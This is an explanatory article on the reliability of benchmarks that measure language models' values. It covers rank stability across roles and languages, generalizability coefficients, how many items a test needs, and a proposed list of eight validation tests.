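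The PVQ-40 profile had almost no correlation with the free-answer profile. The paper reports .037 for 14 configurations, which Didenko and colleagues quote as .0367 and describe as the median correlation within a model. Ratings correlated with the same free answers at .43, so the free-answer scores probably aren't pure noise. But the same program labelled both the rated replies and the free answers, and any tendency to label too much text as benevolent would raise the .43. The PVQ-40 has its own scoring key, so its correlation wouldn't be raised in this way. The .037 is a good reason not to substitute a questionnaire for free text, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

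Models' preference for their own answers is the most consistent finding, but it is weak evidence about their values because a model could prefer its own answer for its style or level of detail.

### Do models keep their rank order?

Didenko and colleagues used their benchmark, GYROval, to ask a narrower question, whether a model that scores higher than another still does so when the setting changes. They measured two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, sacred versus secular values and obedient versus emancipative values. Each of the 224 scenarios has two legitimate options, and a model's score is the share of its answers at the secular or emancipative end.

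They ranked 20 models separately in each of four roles (advising, acting as an agent, choosing for someone, and judging someone else's behaviour) and on each of seven topics. For 11 of the models they also compared English with Russian, and temperature 0 with the developer's recommended temperature.

Kendall's *W* summarises how well several rankings agree. With *m* rankings of *n* models and no ties,

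$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. If four roles rank three models and the models' ranks add up to 5, 8 and 11, the average total is 8. *S* is then 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, and *W* is 12 × 18 / (16 × 24), or .56. If all four roles ranked the models identically, *W* would be 1.

Random rankings give an average *W* of 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of rankings, so two random rankings average .50. A permutation test accounts for this by generating many sets of random rankings, here 20,000, and calculating *W* for each. The observed *W* passes if it is higher than 95% of the random values. *W* also converts to the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings, (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is easier to compare across rows with different numbers of rankings.

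| What changes | Rankings | Obedient–emancipative: *W* (average correlation) | Sacred–secular: *W* (average correlation) | *W* needed to beat 95% of random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | .74 (.65) | .51 (.35) | .37 |
| Topic | 7 | .65 (.59) | .50 (.41) | .22 |
| Language | 2 | .95 (.90) | .90 (.79) | .76 |
| Temperature | 2 | .98 (.97) | .99 (.99) | .76 |

All eight values pass, but beating random rankings is easy. Each role has its own scenarios, which alone changes the rankings somewhat, so Didenko and colleagues also estimated how high the correlations could go if role made no difference. The observed correlations for role reached 82% of this ceiling on the first dimension and 62% on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role, but T-lite moved between 19th and 4th place on the emancipative dimension. The ranking is therefore informative about models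 at the extremes but provides little information about those in the middle.

The scores themselves varied widely by role and topic. The average share of secular or emancipative answers was .573 when models acted as agents and .797 when they judged someone else, a difference of .224. Averages for different topics differed by up to .207. If a company required a score of at least .60, the average model would pass as a judge and fail as an agent. A fixed correction wouldn't remove the effect of role, because models differ in how much they shift. On the emancipative dimension, the gap between a model's highest and lowest role was .071 for DeepSeek v3.2 and .461 for GigaChat 2 Max.

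Stable ranks are enough to show which models are the most and least emancipative, but not to show how emancipative a model is or to apply a rule with a cut-off.

A consistent measurement error can also produce stable ranks. The researchers kept the two options in a fixed order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would score high in every role, topic and language. If models differed only in this tendency, *W* would still be high. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers didn't keep a record of its size or which models it covered.

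### Where the error comes from

A split-half test deals with one source of error, the choice of items. Scores can also change with the wording of the prompt, the answer format or the run. Generalizability theory estimates how much each source contributes, so that researchers can spend their effort where the error is largest. To compare models on one value, they divide the variance in the scores and calculate a generalizability coefficient, *G*:

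$$G=\frac{M}{M+\dfrac{A}{n_i}+\dfrac{B}{n_p}+\dfrac{C}{n_i n_p}+\dfrac{E}{n_i n_p n_r}}$$

*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *A* is how much those differences change from item to item, *B* is how much they change from prompt to prompt, and *C* is how much they depend on particular combinations of item and prompt. *E* is the variation between repeats of the same question. The *n*s are the numbers of items, prompts and repeats. Like other reliability coefficients, *G* runs from 0 to 1.

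Repeats affect only the last term, which is already small because of the numbers of items and prompts, so adding more repeats usually helps least. GYROval, for example, collects 30 or more answers per scenario at temperature 0. Didenko and colleagues calculate that a typical model's thousands of answers carry about as much information as 227 independent ones, roughly one per scenario.

The formula leaves out anything that affects all models equally, such as a role that raises every score by .10. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that such an effect leaves rankings unchanged but makes the level of a score less dependable. Anyone interested in the levels themselves has to add the effect to the error.

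Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the method to preferences about a model's own situation, such as shutdown, losing its memory or having human oversight. Eight models faced 15 such outcomes in five question formats, five times each. Because three models gave too many unusable answers, the analysis covers only five. It estimates how well the formats agree on what is distinctive about each model's preferences. The variance was .0279 for the part that held across formats, .1963 for the part that changed with the format and .3279 for variation between repeats, so

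$$G=\frac{.0279}{.0279+.1963/5+.3279/25}=.35$$

Hung then used the same three numbers to predict *G* for other designs:

| Question formats | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .05 | .10 | .11 |
| 5 | .21 | .35 | .38 |
| 10 | .35 | .52 | .55 |
| 40 | .68 | .81 | .83 |

Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises *G* from .35 to .38, while doubling the formats, also from five to ten, raises it to .52. With five formats, even unlimited repeats would raise *G* only to .42. Reaching .80 would take about 38 formats as varied as the first five. Two of those five were so similar that their average results correlated at .99, and adding more formats like these would help very little.

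A single model's preferences are easier to rank than the low *G* suggests. The .35 excludes preferences that all the models share, because they don't distinguish one model from another. Someone interested in only one model can reasonably count them as part of its profile, and Hung's variances then give about .65.

Didenko and colleagues cite another example, from Dmitrij Żatuchin, in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised the coefficient only from .347 to .365. Solving the formula for these two values gives a limit of about .366, so more repeats would add almost nothing. At the other extreme, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model that graded answers gave the same scores in both runs. The coefficient was 1.000, but any grader that repeats its scores exactly would get the same result, even if it grades badly.

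Variance estimates can also depend heavily on what the researchers include. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed how positively models wrote about 20 brands in eight languages. Language accounted for 26% of the variance with English in the data and 5% without it. Estimates are even less certain when few models are tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a *G* of .251 for five models on four safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to .879, which is too wide to show whether the measure is useless or excellent.

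### Eight tests in order

The tests below start with those whose results determine how to interpret the rest. The pass conditions are proposals based on the evidence so far, and no professional body has adopted them.

| Test | Reason | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated use | A score that ranks one model's values well may be useless for comparing models | Before collecting data, the researchers write down the use, the answer format and the scoring rule |
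| 2. Enough items per value | An average over a few noisy items is mostly error | A pilot suggests that even the value with the fewest scenarios will reach the target reliability |
| 3. Split-half test by scenario, with an interval | Replies to one scenario have quirks in common, and one coefficient can be lucky | The lower end of the 95% interval reaches the target |
| 4. Length-only baseline and two scoring rules | Differences in reply length can look like differences in values | The main finding holds for summed scores and per-token means, and token counts alone don't reproduce it |
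| 5. Option order | A preference for one position can look like a value | The main finding holds in each order, and the researchers report how many answers change |
| 6. Two controls | A measure may be unable to detect values, or may find them everywhere | It recovers a profile that is known to be there and finds nothing when the value labels are random |
| 7. Transfer to another format | A profile may belong to the format rather than the model | On the same situations, two formats agree better than mismatched situations or different models do |
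| 8. Prediction of behaviour | A stable score may have no connection with what the model does for users | In separate conversations, the score predicts new tasks better than a simple rival such as model size |

Test 4 applies only to log-probability scores, and test 5 only to formats that show the model a list of options. Chetvergov and colleagues have a simple way to apply test 5 to choices between two replies, in their case a model's own answer and a ready-made one. A preference counts as +1 or −1 if it survives a change of order and as 0 if it doesn't. The zeros stay in the average, since dropping them could make an inconsistent model look decisive. Order had a significant effect in all 18 configurations with enough data for this test. Ten favoured the first position and eight the second, so averaging over the models cancels out most of the effect.

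For test 6, the human ratings of Value Portrait's replies are a partial control, since they show that the tags carry meaning but not that log-probabilities can reflect it. A model trained to favour a particular value would be a closer control. A control with no real structure matters just as much, because it often gives a result above zero. Hung simulated 200 studies in which the question format had no effect, and the analysis still attributed an average of 28% of the differences between models' preferences to the format. The figure exceeded 36.5% in one simulation out of twenty. A result of 30% from the real data would therefore not have been evidence of a format effect, but the real data gave 87.6%.

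Test 7 needs labels that mean the same thing in both formats. Chetvergov and colleagues found almost no correlation between Value Portrait's tags, which depend on who agrees with a reply, and the values that five programs identified in the text. If one format uses the tags and the other uses a program, the two profiles could differ even for a perfectly consistent model.

Failing an early test usually makes the later results hard to interpret. If a score has a reliability of .10, for example, a low correlation with behaviour is expected. However, success in test 8 can make up for a mediocre result in test 3, because a noisy score that repeatedly predicts behaviour in new models must contain some useful information.

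### Why .70 is not a law

Many researchers treat .70 as the minimum acceptable reliability. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives .70 as adequate for decisions about groups and .80 for decisions about individuals. Hung also describes .70 as the convention for research and .80 for individual cases. A higher threshold for individuals makes sense because errors partly cancel in a group average, while a decision about one model relies on that model's score.

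Nothing changes suddenly at .70, though. The next table shows the typical error in a score and how often a test would put two randomly chosen models in the wrong order, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Reliability | Typical error, in standard deviations of the scores | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .71 | 25% |
| .70 | .55 | 18% |
| .80 | .45 | 15% |
| .90 | .32 | 10% |

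Whether 18% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. It may be fine for a study looking for a broad trend across 50 models, but a buyer choosing between two similar models would want a lower chance of error.

The coefficient also depends on how much the models differ. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one safety scale had a *G* of only .60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed more than on other scales. Adding a few models with very low scores would have raised the coefficient without making any score more accurate, so researchers should also report the typical error in points on the scale.

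The interval in test 3 makes the standard much stricter than requiring only an estimate of .70. With ten values and one model, split-half reliability has to be about .93 before the lower end of its 95% interval reaches .70. None of the eight models in Song and colleagues' study reached that level even on the PVQ-40, where the highest estimate was .88. A full ranking of ten values for a single model is therefore hard to justify. Researchers whose scores fall short can still report that two values far apart in the profile differ, with an interval for that difference.

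Intervals made by resampling the scenarios can also be too low. Didenko and colleagues found that resampling added noise and usually lowered the agreement between rankings, and two of their twelve intervals lay entirely below the value they were meant to contain. The lower end of such an interval is therefore a cautious estimate, but the agreement may be higher than the upper end.

### How many items are enough?

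Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for length shows how much longer a test has to be to raise its reliability from *r* to a target *R*:

$$t=\frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

Suppose a test measures a value with 9 items and has a reliability of .20. To reach .80, the test must be .80 × .80 / (.20 × .20) = 16 times as long, or 144 items. Reaching .70 would take 84 items, and reaching .90 would take 324.

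These figures are realistic for generation-probability scores. Value Portrait has 9 scenarios for self-direction, and the estimated reliability of that score was about .25 in the model with the clearest results. The new items must also come from new scenarios.

With Value Portrait's method, finding 144 scenarios for self-direction would take about 1,660 queries and 380,000 human ratings. This assumes the rate at which Han and colleagues found the first 9, which took 104 queries and about 24,000 ratings. Writing replies for a particular value might reduce the number of ratings needed. Without a target, only 11 of 520 replies, or 2%, received the self-direction tag. If replies written for self-direction succeeded at Han and colleagues' rate of 11.25%, about 1,280 replies to different queries and 59,000 ratings would be enough.

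Making each item less noisy would help as much as adding items. If subtracting the average of all the replies to a scenario removed half of the error variance, 72 items would be as reliable as 144 without the subtraction. The subtraction is worth trying first because it requires no new data.

The starting reliability of .20 is uncertain. The test needs 204 items if the true reliability is .15 and 84 if it is .30, so researchers should plan with the lower end of the pilot's interval. Adding more items of the same kind also can't correct a flaw they share, such as every power reply being too long.

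### Which tests matter for which use

| Use | Most important tests | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the values within one model | 2, 3 and 4 | The split-half test has to compare the ten values within that model |
| Comparing models on one value | 3, 5 and 7 | The split-half test has to compare models; answer habits can create the differences, and raw log-probability scores are not comparable |
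| Finding out what training changed | 4 and 6 | A control model needs similar training without the value |
| Deciding whether a model is suitable for a job | 7 and 8 | Levels matter as well as ranks, so the test should use the role the model will have |

Several tests take so little work that there is little excuse for leaving them out. Writing down the measure's intended use takes an hour. Anyone who has saved the score of each reply can run the split-half test, the length baseline and the random-label control, and apply the second scoring rule, without querying a model again.

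Reversing the options doubles the number of requests, but researchers can often offset this by cutting repeats. GYROval used 30 answers to each of 225 questions for most models, or 6,750 requests per model. Asking each question once in each order would take 450 requests.

Testing another format takes more requests. The full set of ratings, choices and free answers in Chetvergov and colleagues' study took 27,904 requests per configuration, compared with 40 for the PVQ-40, mostly because the collections are large. A smaller study can be quick. Hung made 11,528 requests to eight models in 102 minutes.

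Tests of behaviour are the most expensive, because people have to design realistic tasks and judge at least some of the results. They also need many models, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 takes about 50. A developer needs these tests to use the score as evidence that a model is safe, but a researcher who only wants to describe how a model fills in a questionnaire can skip them.
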